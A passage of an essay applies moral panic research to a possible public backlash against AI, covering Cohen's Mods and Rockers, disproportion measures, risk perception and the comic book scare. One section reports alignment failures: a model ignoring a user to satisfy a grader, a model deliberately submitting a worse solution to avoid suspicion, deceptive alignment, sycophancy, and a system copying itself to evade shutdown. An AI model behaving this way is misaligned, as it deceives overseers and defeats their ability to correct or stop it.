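# Would a mass public backlash against AI target real risks or imagined ones?

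## Moral panics and the AI failures researchers fear

A moral panic is a burst of public alarm and hostility over a supposed threat, out of proportion to the harm the threat does. Sociologists developed the idea around 1970 to explain why newspapers, courts and politicians sometimes treat a small problem as a national emergency. Researchers have since applied it to street crime, drug use, child abuse, immigration and violent films. Now that a large part of the public fears artificial intelligence (AI), the idea is an obvious one to apply.

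*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of American adults held that view. Unease this widespread can grow into a backlash, meaning broad public opposition that shows in polls, protests, votes, lawsuits or laws. Laws that come out of a backlash may stay in force for decades, so it matters which risks the public targets. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, fear fairly specific failures, such as systems that deceive the people checking them or that nobody can switch off. A public movement against AI might press for rules that reduce those dangers. It might also focus on dangers that are trivial or imaginary, or on real ones that have little to do with what the researchers fear.

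To judge any scare of this kind, it helps to ask whether the harm was real, whether the concern was in proportion to the harm, whether the reaction targeted the cause, and whether the resulting rules lasted and worked.

### Cohen and the Mods and Rockers

The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the idea of moral panic its standard form. In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), he studied the British reaction to two teenage styles of the 1960s, the scooter-riding Mods and the motorcycling Rockers. The trouble began over a cold, wet Easter in 1964 at Clacton, a small resort on the east coast of England. Young people with little to do heard rumours that cafés and bars were refusing to serve some of them. Groups scuffled and threw stones, some broke windows and wrecked beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol into the air. The police arrested 97 people.

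On the Monday, nearly every national newspaper ran a leading report on the trouble at Clacton. The *Daily Telegraph*'s headline was "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups". Local authorities later estimated the damage at £513, and the three resorts that had similar trouble at Whitsun, the late-spring holiday, estimated theirs at £750 in total. Only 24 of the people arrested at Clacton faced charges, one of them for getting an ice-cream worth seven pence by fraud, and only about a tenth of the 24 faced a charge involving violence.

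In Cohen's account, a panic typically begins when a condition, event or group comes to look like a threat to a society's values. The mass media present it in stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians take a moral stand against it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. The authorities work out ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. Then the condition disappears, drops out of sight, or gets worse and becomes more visible.

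Cohen took part of this scheme from research on physical disasters, which describes a sequence of warning, impact, "inventory" (when survivors take stock), rescue and recovery. Unlike a flood, though, teenage misbehavior may get worse when people react harshly to it. Punishment can isolate the group, whose members then come to see themselves as outsiders and act the part, which brings more punishment. The main rivalry at Clacton was between Londoners and locals, and the split into Mods and Rockers hardened later, partly because of the publicity. Critcher (2008) points out in *Moral Panic Analysis* that evidence for the full loop was harder to find. Cohen came to regard the link between the panic and its folk devils, the people it blames, as the weakest in the book.

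Critcher finds four groups of actors in Cohen's account. The mass media matter most at the start. Moral entrepreneurs campaign for society to condemn and control some behavior or thing. The "control culture" consists of those with the power to act on the complaint, such as police, courts and politicians. The public, in whose name the others act, can accept the newspapers' basic picture while doubting much of the detail.

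Cohen divided the media's role into exaggeration, prediction and symbolization. Exaggeration came partly from ordinary newsroom habits. If one boat overturned, the report said "boats" had, and a headline announcing violence could run above a story that described none. One boy told the Margate magistrates that he would pay his £75 fine by cheque, and the story spread as a sign of how rich these young people were. Three days later he admitted that he had no bank account and had never signed a cheque. Cohen heard the story again at a magistrates' conference in 1968.

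Almost every report assumed that the same thing would happen again. Television interviewers asked teenagers about their plans for the next holiday. When the next holiday was quiet, that became a story too, and the *Daily Mirror* ran one report under the headline "Hastings – Without Them". Cohen thought that such predictions helped cause the events they predicted.

Symbolization began when the word "Mod" came to stand for a delinquent. Certain clothes then came to stand for a Mod, and after that a scooter or a fur-collared anorak was enough to provoke hostility without any bad behavior. A Dublin newspaper put "Mutilated Mod Dead In Park" under a headline about terror at English resorts. The dead man had worn a "mod jacket", but his killer had stabbed him in Birmingham, far from the sea, before the trouble at the resorts started.

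Parliament passed a bill on criminal damage in direct response to the disturbances, and toughened a drugs bill it was already considering. According to Critcher, Cohen thought these measures were as much a ritual as an attempt to fix the problem. He also thought adults were reacting as much to what the young people represented, a newly affluent Britain that many had mixed feelings about, as to anything they did on the beach.

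Something did happen at Clacton. Cohen is explicit that the label "moral panic" implies that people have exaggerated a problem, either in itself or compared with more serious ones, not that the problem is imaginary. A moral panic can therefore be about something harmful, which is the possibility to keep in mind with AI.

### Five criteria and three explanations

Cohen described how a panic unfolds. In *Moral Panics* (2009, first published in 1994), the sociologists Goode and Ben-Yehuda proposed five criteria for judging whether one is under way. The first is concern, meaning that people worry more than before about some group's behavior, which researchers can track through opinion polls, press coverage and lobbying. The second is hostility toward the group as an enemy of respectable society. The third is some consensus, at least within a sizeable part of society, that the threat is real,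 serious and caused by the group. The fourth is disproportionality, meaning that public concern exceeds what the objective harm would justify, and campaigners may inflate or invent statistics to support that concern. The fifth is volatility, meaning that the panic flares up and dies down quickly, though the same issue may return.

Disproportionality is the most important criterion, because the other four alone would describe any successful campaign against a real evil. It is also the hardest to establish. Polls and headlines can show concern, hostility and consensus, but showing disproportion requires an independent estimate of the harm. The worst harms feared from AI lie in the future, and experts disagree about how likely they are.

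In *On the concept of moral panic*, Garland (2008) argues that the five criteria leave out an essential part of Cohen's idea, the belief that the bad behavior is a symptom of a wider moral decline ("it's not just this"). He also separates moral panics, which involve disapproval of a moral threat, from reactions to material hazards such as nuclear accidents or global warming, where people fear for their health and safety. Much of the worry about AI is of the second kind, since a person can fear losing control of a machine without thinking anybody wicked. Garland allows that the two often blur, because fear of a hazard tends to become anger at whoever is responsible for it. Still, not every technology scare is a moral panic in Cohen's full sense, though for any of them we can ask whether the fear is in proportion to the danger.

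The folk devils may differ as well. Cohen thought a suitable folk devil was a soft target with little power and no access to the press. A seventeen-year-old office boy at Clacton fits that description much better than an AI company with lawyers and lobbyists. When the accused can answer back, Garland expects something closer to a culture war, with organized groups on both sides.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda weigh three explanations of where moral panics come from. On the grassroots account, a panic expresses anxieties that are already widespread, whatever sets it off. On the elite-engineered account, powerful people stir up alarm about a problem they know is exaggerated, to distract from problems they cannot or will not solve. On the interest-group account, panics start in the middle ranks of power, among professional associations, churches, police forces and campaigning organizations. The two sociologists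 give elites a marginal role and think the most effective panics combine popular feeling with middle-class agitation.

The American campaign over missing children in the 1980s, which Critcher retells from a study by the sociologist Joel Best, shows the combination. In 1981 a stranger abducted and murdered a boy named Adam Walsh in Florida, and his parents became prominent activists. Campaigners claimed that 1.5 million American children went missing each year. Congress set up a national system for recording missing persons in 1982 and a national center for missing and exploited children in 1984. Journalists began to attack the figures in 1985 and attention declined, but the laws had already passed.

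Alarm about AI does not fit neatly into any of the three accounts. It draws on popular feeling, campaign groups promote it, and Ortutay and Sanders note that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown. Those calls are no evidence that the leaders know the danger is exaggerated, as the elite-engineered account requires. Nor does the origin of a scare settle whether the danger is real, since an interest group can be right.

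### What alignment researchers worry about

To judge whether a backlash would target real risks, we need to know what those risks are. Alignment researchers think in terms of failure modes, which are specific ways an AI system can go wrong. Five of them come up repeatedly.

Reward seeking arises from the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers hope the model will learn to do the task, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example from a version of OpenAI's o3 model that had received no safety training. A user asked for an odd number, but data visible to the model indicated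 that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the user's request. A reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. They behave differently when the grader is mistaken or absent, which is when people most need to rely on the model.

A system deceives its overseers when it gives the people or programs that check it a false picture of its conduct or abilities. Højmark and colleagues cite a case Anthropic documented in its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". At the extreme, a model might behave perfectly throughout training and testing, then act quite differently once in use. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and it is especially worrying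 because good test results would no longer be evidence of safety.

Sycophancy is a more familiar failure, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their welfare. For example, a chatbot might praise a business plan that contains a ruinous arithmetic error. Sycophancy can have the same cause as reward seeking, since training on people's ratings will encourage flattery if people rate flattering answers highly.

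Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. For example, a company might let an AI system run its computer network, find that the system is doing damage, and try to shut it down, then discover that it has copied itself to machines elsewhere. Most scenarios in which AI threatens human survival involve a larger version of this.

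The fifth worry is that AI research could come to move faster than people can check it, because companies use AI to help build better AI. A laboratory's models might propose and test a thousand changes to the next model every day, while the safety staff can examine twenty. This problem lies more in the research process than in any one system, and it could let the other four go unnoticed. Each new model might then pass its faults on to its successor.

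Many things people dislike about AI are not on this list, and some of them are serious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has separate chapters on malicious use, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons; malfunctions, including loss of control; and systemic risks, including effects on jobs. Malicious use may involve no alignment failure with respect to the user. When a model writes a fraudster's emails as instructed, the harm comes from the fraudster. The public is also more concerned about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, by 52% to 33% of Americans in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

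Job loss is even further from the researchers' list of AI failures. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, is afraid that the technology will work and that self-driving trucks will run up and down the interstate day and night.

These dangers overlap somewhat. A criminal can exploit a model's weakness for flattery, and a company that cuts staff to save money may also cut the people who supervised its AI. But the causes differ enough that a remedy for one danger can leave another untouched. For example, retraining grants for truck drivers would not make a model more honest with its testers.

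### Too much fear, or fear of the wrong thing

The phrase "moral panic" tends to conflate two complaints. Disproportion is the gap between how much concern a threat attracts and how much its harm warrants. Misdirection means aiming concern or rules at something other than the cause of the harm, whatever the amount of concern. Cohen made a similar distinction when he wrote that sociologists who exposed panics wanted to show both that people had overreacted "in some quantitative sense" and that the reaction was misplaced because its target was not the real problem.

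People who believed alarming news reports about methamphetamine had a disproportionate fear of a real danger. Goode and Ben-Yehuda accept that the drug is harmful, but they doubt the reports that trying it once causes instant addiction.

The public reaction to the murder of James Bulger shows how alarm can be misdirected. Two ten-year-old boys killed Bulger, who was two, near Liverpool in 1993. After the judge suggested that violent films might be part of the explanation, newspapers focused on a horror video, *Child's Play 3*, which the father of one of the boys had supposedly rented. *The Sun* staged a public burning of horror videos. Months later, a senior police officer disclosed that checks of the family homes and rental records had found no sign that the boys had seen that film or anything like it. Cohen also thought the alarm was excessive, since children very rarely kill other children,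 but blaming the film would have been a mistake however much alarm was justified.

Symbolization probably makes a backlash more likely to target the wrong thing, because people can see an anorak, a video cassette or a building full of computers, but not a grader rewarding a model for the wrong behavior.

People can also worry too little about a serious harm. Garland places moral panic at one end of a range of public reactions and denial, the refusal to respond to something grave, at the other. He describes how Philip Jenkins, a scholar of moral panics, began a book to debunk fears about child pornography on the internet but found so much of it that he tried to raise the alarm instead.

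A backlash against AI could exaggerate the risks or support the wrong remedy without doing both. The public might greatly overestimate the chance of catastrophe and still demand that outsiders test new models for deception, which is one of the failures researchers fear. Or it might worry about loss of control as much as the evidence warrants, but support a law that only keeps chatbots out of classrooms. Advice to calm down would be sound in the first case, but in the second it would weaken a justified concern and leave the irrelevant law in place.

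## How to tell whether public fear is out of proportion

Researchers measure public concern in poll answers, newspaper articles and new laws, but they measure harm in deaths, injuries and money, and no formula converts one into the other. A sociologist who wants to show that people overreacted therefore has to look for indirect signs, such as people citing a false statistic or neglecting an equally large danger. Some of these signs are fairly reliable, but most work badly for future harms.

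### Inflated figures and neglected harms

Goode and Ben-Yehuda, who made disproportion one of their five criteria for a moral panic, suggest four indicators of it: campaigners exaggerate figures, campaigners make figures up, the public ignores other dangers that do equal or greater harm, or attention to a problem rises and falls while the problem stays the same.

The claim that 1.5 million American children went missing every year is a standard example of exaggeration, but claims about human trafficking are harder to judge. In 2000 Congress passed a law against trafficking whose text gives a figure of 50,000 women and children brought into the United States each year. The law created 42 task forces and authorized an initial $150 million. More than six years later the government had found very few victims, and a Dallas charity with federal money to look for them had found three in a year.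 This gap gives good reason to doubt the figure of 50,000, but traffickers hide their victims, and victims may be afraid of the police, so the number of documented cases is only a minimum. Goode and Ben-Yehuda therefore go further than their evidence when they conclude that forced prostitution is "virtually nonexistent" in the United States.

It is easier to prove that a case was invented than that a problem was exaggerated. Goode (2008), in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, describes how the journalist Janet Cooke fabricated a story about an eight-year-old heroin addict. The press also claimed that such children were common in the inner city, and her story supported the false impression that there were thousands. But exposing the story did not establish how many child addicts there really were.

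To show that people ignore equal or worse harms, Goode compares crack cocaine with alcohol. In the late 1980s reporters claimed that crack was uniquely capable of permanently damaging unborn children, which turned out to be false. Alcohol does cause permanent damage to fetuses, yet it attracted far less outrage. Such a comparison works without knowing how much concern a harm deserves, because it assumes only that similar harms deserve similar concern. But it doesn't show which reaction was wrong, and part of the gap may have come from too little worry about drinking.

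One sign that public fear is out of proportion is that attention to a harm changes while the harm does not. Goode and Ben-Yehuda describe the "sexual psychopath" laws that a dozen American states and the District of Columbia passed between 1937 and 1950. The laws typically followed a few serious sex crimes in quick succession, with national publicity, mass meetings and magazine articles with titles like "How Safe Is Your Daughter?" Neither the fear nor the law followed a rise in sex crimes in any of the states.

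This indicator can mislead when people discover a harm late. If a town has drunk lead from its pipes for thirty years, attention will jump when somebody tests the water, although the water is no worse than it was the day before. Garland makes a similar point about child abuse. Some of the alarm was about satanic rituals that seem never to have happened, but ordinary neglect and violence were real, and people would have demanded action once they could see them, even without any hysteria.

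### Goode's test on LSD

Goode applied these ideas to the American reaction to LSD in the 1960s. In 1966 the chair of a New Jersey commission on narcotics called LSD "the greatest threat facing the country today" and considered it more dangerous than the Vietnam War. Newspapers falsely reported that six young men had gone blind after taking the drug and staring at the sun for hours. In 1967 the journal *Science* published a study suggesting that LSD damaged chromosomes. A detailed refutation in 1971 received much less attention.

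Goode accepts that LSD could be harmful. He argues that alcohol can also cause hallucinations, delusions and a belief that one is invulnerable, but it provoked no comparable fear at the time. He also lists clues that a panic may be under way. Horror stories turn out to be false, or people describe rare bad outcomes as typical. Speakers use words like "epidemic", "plague" and "scourge". Politicians propose to suspend constitutional protections, and activists attach their own causes to the issue.

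The clues about accuracy are the most useful, because anyone can check a story or count how often an outcome occurs. Heated language is much weaker evidence, since people also use words like "plague" when the danger is real. The test also has a gap, because Goode criticizes journalists for never asking what proportion of LSD users "went crazy" or jumped off buildings, but does not give the proportion himself. Without it, we can tell that the press was careless and that some of its claims were false, but not how much the public overestimated the danger.

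Goode calls the chromosome study shoddy and says a reporter could have discovered its faults by phoning an expert, but the refutation he cites came four years later. A parent who read in 1967 that a leading scientific journal had linked LSD to genetic damage had some reason to worry, even though the worry proved mistaken.

### News coverage and deaths

A simpler method is to compare how much news coverage a danger gets with how many people it kills. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic did this for two American newspapers in *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (1979). Diseases killed almost a hundred times as many people as homicide, but the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease. Goode and Ben-Yehuda repeat a later example from the sociologist Barry Glassner. Journalists declared "road rage" a plague, and it attracted more public concern than drunk driving.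 Road rage killed a couple of dozen American motorists a year, while crashes involving alcohol killed roughly 16,000 people.

Newspapers do not try to cover deaths in proportion. They treat a murder as more newsworthy than another death from heart disease, and readers may know this. Coverage is also a poor substitute for public concern. *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm* (Hier, 2002) reports the sociologist Sheldon Ungar's argument that researchers often lack direct evidence of public involvement, such as boycotts, protests or vigilante groups, and use press coverage or new laws instead. Reporters and legislators are several steps removed from the general public, so a newspaper campaign may leave most readers unmoved. This is less of a problem for AI, because pollsters ask people about it directly.

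Counting deaths is a bigger problem, because it makes any coverage of a danger that has not yet killed anyone look excessive. An engineer's warning about a cracked dam would count as alarmism until the dam burst and killed someone.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Psychologists have studied why people fear some dangers more than the death tolls would suggest. Slovic summarized the best-known work in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, both ranked nuclear power first. Members of a business and professional club ranked it eighth, and experts in risk assessment ranked it twentieth. The experts ranked motor vehicles first and X-rays seventh, while the League members ranked X-rays twenty-second.

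Factual errors only partly explained the public's view of nuclear power. When the researchers asked for the number of deaths in an average year, the League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of all 30 items, but they still ranked it as the riskiest. Many of them expected a very large number of deaths in a disastrous year.

Slovic found that lay ratings of risk depended heavily on dread and unfamiliarity. Dreaded hazards seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. Unfamiliar hazards are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored very high on both. The more dread a hazard inspired, the more people wanted the government to regulate it strictly. Experts' ratings followed expected annual deaths much more closely than lay ratings did.

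So the two sides partly disagreed about what "risk" means. Someone who cares about the worst year as well as the average one isn't making an arithmetic mistake. It also seems reasonable to object more strongly to a danger imposed by others than to one you choose, like skiing. But people can also dread a vivid danger that is very unlikely, so Slovic's ratings explain why people are afraid but don't show whether they should be.

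Advanced AI is new and poorly understood, and the scenarios that alignment researchers describe are catastrophic and hard to control. Based on Slovic's findings, we would expect the public to fear it strongly whether or not those scenarios are likely. The strength of the fear is therefore weak evidence about how likely they are.

### Love Canal and the EPA's ranking

Differences between public and expert rankings can affect what governments do. In 1987 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published *Unfinished Business*, in which about 75 of its managers and specialists ranked 31 environmental problems separately for cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and damage to things like property and crops. They then compared the results with opinion polls and the agency's own work. The public put hazardous waste near the top, while the EPA's staff ranked it medium or low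 on most counts. The staff were more worried about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, and other indoor air pollution, which the public hardly noticed. The agency's priorities were closer to the public's ranking than to its own experts'.

Much of the fear of hazardous waste came from Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical company buried about 20,000 tons of chemical waste there in an abandoned canal. It then sold the land to the school board for a dollar. The board built a school on the site, and developers built houses around it. By 1978 chemicals were seeping into basements, and residents blamed the chemicals for miscarriages and birth defects. The state and President Carter declared emergencies, and hundreds of families moved out. In December 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law. It gave the EPA the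 power to make polluters clean up such sites and created a fund, mostly from taxes on oil and chemicals, to clean up sites where nobody else would pay.

If we judge by the experts' ranking, this looks out of proportion. One frightening case led to an expensive program for a medium-sized problem, while radon kept killing people in their homes with little public attention.

Later research complicates the verdict. In *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (2011), the economists Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti examined births near Superfund sites in five large states between 1989 and 2003. To help separate the effect of a cleanup from other changes in the area, they compared mothers living within 2 kilometers of a site with those living 2 to 5 kilometers away, before and after the cleanup. Before a cleanup, living close to a site was associated with a 20% to 25% higher risk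 of birth defects.

This does not prove that the public's ranking was right. Serious birth defects are uncommon, so a 25% increase affects a small share of births, and radon may still do more damage in total. But the residents of Love Canal had complained about birth defects, and it now appears that waste sites can cause them. The EPA's staff had incomplete data and used their own judgment to fill the gaps. They also left out matters that Slovic's subjects cared about, such as whether people had chosen to take the risk. An expert ranking is usually the best measure available, but it can be wrong, and it may leave out things that matter.

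### Disputes over the yardstick

Some critics think it is hopeless to try to judge whether public fear is out of proportion. In 1986 the criminologist P. A. J. Waddington made this case against *Policing the Crisis*, in which Stuart Hall and colleagues described British alarm about street robbery, or "mugging", in the early 1970s as a moral panic. Waddington argued that they had misread the crime figures by confusing the rate of increase with the size of the increase. If a city has 1,000 robberies one year, 1,500 the next and 2,100 the year after, the growth rate falls from 50% to 40%, but the annual increase rises from 500 robberies to 600.

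Waddington's more basic objection is that Hall and colleagues contrasted the panic with a "sober, realistic" view of crime without saying how much concern such a view would involve. Cavanagh (2007), in *Taxonomies of anxiety*, cites a similar point from the criminologist Richard Sparks, that anyone who calls a fear excessive must have some appropriate level of fear in mind. Researchers who cannot say what that level is are only giving their opinion when they call a fear excessive. Comparing similar harms, as Goode does with crack and alcohol, avoids part of this difficulty because it shows that two reactions are inconsistent, though it does not establish the right reaction to either.

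The sociologists Benjamin Cornwell and Annulla Linders attacked the LSD case in 2002. They argued that disproportion is too hard to establish for the idea of a moral panic to be useful, and that the reaction to LSD was in proportion to the threat. Goode replies that if nobody can compare concern with harm, then nobody can say that the two matched. This is a good answer to Cornwell and Linders, but not to a critic who makes only the first claim.

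They also pointed out that people alarmed about LSD did not behave like people in a disaster such as the 1977 Beverly Hills Supper Club fire, where the danger was immediate. Goode answers that Cohen meant the comparison with disasters only loosely. A new drug does not threaten people the way a burning building does, and a natural disaster does not usually have a folk devil.

Simon Watney, who wrote about the reaction to AIDS in the 1980s, argued that sociologists who call a reaction disproportionate are measuring it only against their own picture of reality, not against reality itself. Garland answers by separating questions of fact from questions of value. Researchers can get fairly solid evidence about how often something happens, how much damage it does and even how large a risk is, but such evidence cannot settle how wicked it is. In *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic*,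 Goode and Ben-Yehuda defend themselves similarly, distinguishing material threats from moral ones and treating exaggeration as something research can test.

This seems right, and it applies to AI. How often a model deceives its testers is a question of fact, but whether a company may expose other people to a small chance of disaster without asking them is mostly a question of value. Someone who objects to this however small the risk may not be overestimating it.

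Researchers' own values can still influence which reactions they call panics. Garland observes that sociologists rarely use the label when they share the concern. His main example is Philip Jenkins, who set out to debunk fears about child abuse images online and came to share those fears. Jenkins had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were "vastly overblown", and he believed that the criminal law should stay out of personal morality, but he concluded that much of this material was worse than most people could imagine.

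The press coverage could easily have misled him, because it had many of the features on Goode's list. Cavanagh describes British newspapers in the late 1990s warning of international networks of abusers and of ordinary people becoming "hooked". In 1996 *The Observer* singled out two people who worked for internet services as key links in a chain of abusers. A researcher who read only the newspapers might have confidently diagnosed a panic, and would have been wrong about the size of the problem.

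The word "panic" encourages this mistake because it implies in advance that people are overreacting. *The Idea of Moral Panic*, by David, Rohloff and colleagues, reports that Cohen became uncomfortable with that implication. He came to argue that there could be "good" moral panics, and that people react too little to torture and genocide. The paper suggests that Critcher would consider a good moral panic a contradiction in terms.

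### Harms that have not happened yet

All the measures so far rely on a harm that somebody can count. Ungar argued in 2001 that many modern fears, such as those about nuclear power or pollution, instead concern what might happen and rest on disputed scientific claims. As Cavanagh sets out the argument, the harm is always yet to happen, so there is nothing to compare the fear with and it makes no sense to call the fear exaggerated. Ungar also thought that blame in such cases passes from one institution to another rather than settling on a folk devil.

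According to Cavanagh, Hier replied in 2003 that the two sorts of fear were merging, since people increasingly treat risks as moral issues with culprits and victims. Cavanagh's own reply draws on her study of British newspapers, which combined folk devils with the language of risk assessment. They would put a lurid account of a predator alongside a finding that one in ten children had met somebody in person after an online encounter. They also described the internet mainly in terms of what it was about to become. Such prediction was not new, since Cohen had found plenty of it in reports on the Mods and Rockers. So we cannot neatly sort fears into moral panics, which can be judged disproportionate, and risks, which cannot.

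These replies show that Ungar drew the line too sharply, but they do not explain how to measure a harm that has not happened. Suppose that a catastrophe would kill ten million people, and that informed estimates of its probability range from 0.1% to 10%. The usual way to weigh such a risk is to multiply deaths by probability. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths at 0.1% and a million at 10%, so the warranted level of concern varies a hundredfold. If the public is as worried as it would be about 100,000 expected deaths, it is ten times too worried on the low estimate and ten times too calm on the high one. A better opinion poll would not help, because the uncertainty is about the probability of the catastrophe.

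People may reasonably give extra weight to very large disasters, as Slovic's subjects seemed to. Doing so raises both the low and high ends of the range of warranted concern but doesn't narrow the range.

Even so, Ungar's conclusion is too strong. Whichever estimate is right, a public that treated the catastrophe as certain would be overestimating the risk at least tenfold. It would be worrying too little if it never thought about the catastrophe, even if the risk were only 0.1%. A forecast also usually depends on some claims about the present, which researchers can test. For example, they can run experiments to find out whether today's models ignore their users to score well with a grader.

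In these cases, it is easier to tell whether the measures people demand would help than how afraid people ought to be. A law that would do nothing to make the catastrophe less likely has the wrong target, whether the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%.

### False alarms and hindsight

Critics of precautionary regulation, meaning regulation before there is firm proof of harm, often argue that most past alarms about technology were false, which would be a reason to discount a new one. To check this claim, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed specialists, and found 88 supposed cases of regulation against dangers that did not exist. They counted a case as a false alarm only if the authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the risk was not there.

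Only four of the 88 met both conditions. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later account for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner explain what happened to the rest. About a third were real dangers, including acid rain. A federal program reported in 1996 that acid rain had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests, though critics had said it posed little or no threat to American forests. For about another third, the evidence was still uncertain. The remaining cases included scares that had led to no regulation, and dangers that critics had dismissed after looking at only one of the possible harms.

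The four confirmed false alarms were about a blight on American corn, the sweetener saccharin, irradiating food to kill germs, and swine flu. At least the saccharin alarm was reasonable at the time. Saccharin gave rats bladder cancer, and when American regulators required a warning label in 1977, nobody could have known that the mechanism does not seem to apply to people.

The swine flu case began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and until then a new strain had never been known to appear without causing a major epidemic. President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the entire population. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December the authorities had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal, of a rare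 nerve disease that was more common among vaccinated people. Hansen and Tickner say the decision to vaccinate was not obviously wrong, even with hindsight, but they think the officials should have listened more to dissenters. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

The review makes it hard to argue that governments constantly regulate imaginary dangers, but it does not show that false alarms are rare in general. Its 88 cases came from lists drawn up by critics, so they are not a fair sample, and some of the undecided third may yet prove to be false alarms. The definition also excludes scares that did not lead to government restrictions. The best-known is the fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which grew out of a 1998 study of 12 children. Large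 studies found no link, but vaccination rates in Britain fell. This omission is serious when judging public backlash, because the public can do harm even when regulators do not act.

Lists of past panics have the opposite fault. Their compilers know how each story ended, and hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it has happened, makes the people who worried look sillier than they were. In their preface, Goode and Ben-Yehuda include swine flu and the Y2K problem among the fears that caused needless concern. Y2K was the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000 because their software could not handle the date. Goode and Ben-Yehuda note that the problems were minor and scattered, but companies and governments had spent years repairing their software. The lack of serious failures might mean that there had been little danger, or that the repairs had worked.

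Collections of past scares can't tell us how often public alarm is justified, because writers choose the cases by how they turned out. Scares that fizzle out go into books about panics, such as Goode and Ben-Yehuda's *Moral Panics*, which could leave a reader thinking that the public is usually hysterical. Scares that prove justified go into other books as warnings. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* contained only cases in which people had ignored early warnings, so a reader could conclude that the public is usually too complacent.

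### The four questions

Asking the same four questions about each scare is therefore better than asking whether it belongs on a list of panics. Superfund shows how the questions work.

Judging whether a fear was out of proportion should include asking whether the harm was real, using the best evidence available now but allowing for what people could have known at the time. Chemicals really were buried at Love Canal, and later evidence on birth defects suggests that such waste sites do harm people.

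The evidence usually lets us judge whether public concern matched the size of a danger only by comparing that danger with similar ones. For a future harm, the answer may have to be a range. Americans probably worried too much about hazardous waste compared with radon, though the EPA's experts may have underrated the risk from waste.

A public reaction targets the cause of a harm if the measures people demand would reduce that harm. The reaction at Love Canal met this test, because residents wanted to get away from the chemicals and the law required polluters to clean them up.

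One test is whether the rules lasted and whether they worked. A law can survive for decades without doing much good, or work well until its funding runs out. Superfund is still in force, although Congress let its taxes lapse in 1995 and restored them only in 2021 and 2022. Babies born near cleaned-up sites seem to have been healthier.

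## Comic books and later scares about children's media

The American campaign against comic books is a well-documented example of a technology panic, one of the recurring waves of alarm about new technologies and, often, their effect on children. The campaign became a national issue in 1948, led to Senate hearings in 1954, and produced a set of rules that lasted until 2011. Some writers cite such scares to argue that the fear of AI will fade too.

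### Wertham's campaign

More than 90% of American children and more than 80% of teenagers read comics in those years, according to market surveys cited in an article from the University of Illinois News Bureau. *The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954* (Hastings, 2022) reports that by 1954 publishers were selling about 1.2 billion comic books a year, mostly to children. About 20 million copies a month were crime or horror comics.

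The communication scholar Amy Kiste Nyberg traces the opposition to teachers, who complained in the 1930s that comics spoiled children's reading. Churches and civic groups then objected to scantily clad women and glamorous villains. After the Second World War, when Americans were worried about juvenile delinquency, psychiatrists joined in.

The most prominent was Fredric Wertham, who had founded a clinic in Harlem for people who could not otherwise get psychiatric help. According to Allen (2010), in *Seduction of the Innocent*, Wertham's research on the harm done by segregation played a part in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court case against segregated schools. In a 1948 article for *Collier's* magazine, he called comic books "a distinct influencing factor" in the case of every delinquent or disturbed child he and his colleagues had studied.

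Even if this was true, it proved very little, because when more than 90% of children read comics, nearly all delinquents will be comic readers whether or not comics do any harm. Wertham needed to compare delinquents with similar children who stayed out of trouble. His broad definition of a "crime comic" made the problem worse. Carol Tilley, a library scholar who later studied his papers, wrote in Boing Boing (2013) that a cowboy bleeding after a fight was enough to qualify. Nearly all of the 600 or so titles on sale met the definition.

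Some towns burned comics. In the autumn of 1948, David Mace, an eighth grader in Spencer, West Virginia, spent almost a month collecting them door to door with a teacher's encouragement. He then burned more than 2,000 in front of a crowd of 600, and some of the children cried. Washington Monthly (2008), reviewing David Hajdu's history of the scare, says such burnings soon became commonplace. But A Crisis of Innocence's *Anti-Comics Campaigns*, part of a Toronto university's online archive, says they were not very common. It says newspapers over-reported them because they made a good spectacle, which would mean the press exaggerated the backlash as well as the danger.

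Wertham wanted to stop sales to children under 16. Many states considered restrictions but did not adopt them, partly because the Supreme Court had struck down a state law against crime literature in 1948, according to History Matters' *Good Shall Triumph over Evil*. Publishers wrote a code of conduct that year, but only a third of them signed it.

### The Senate hearings and the Comics Code

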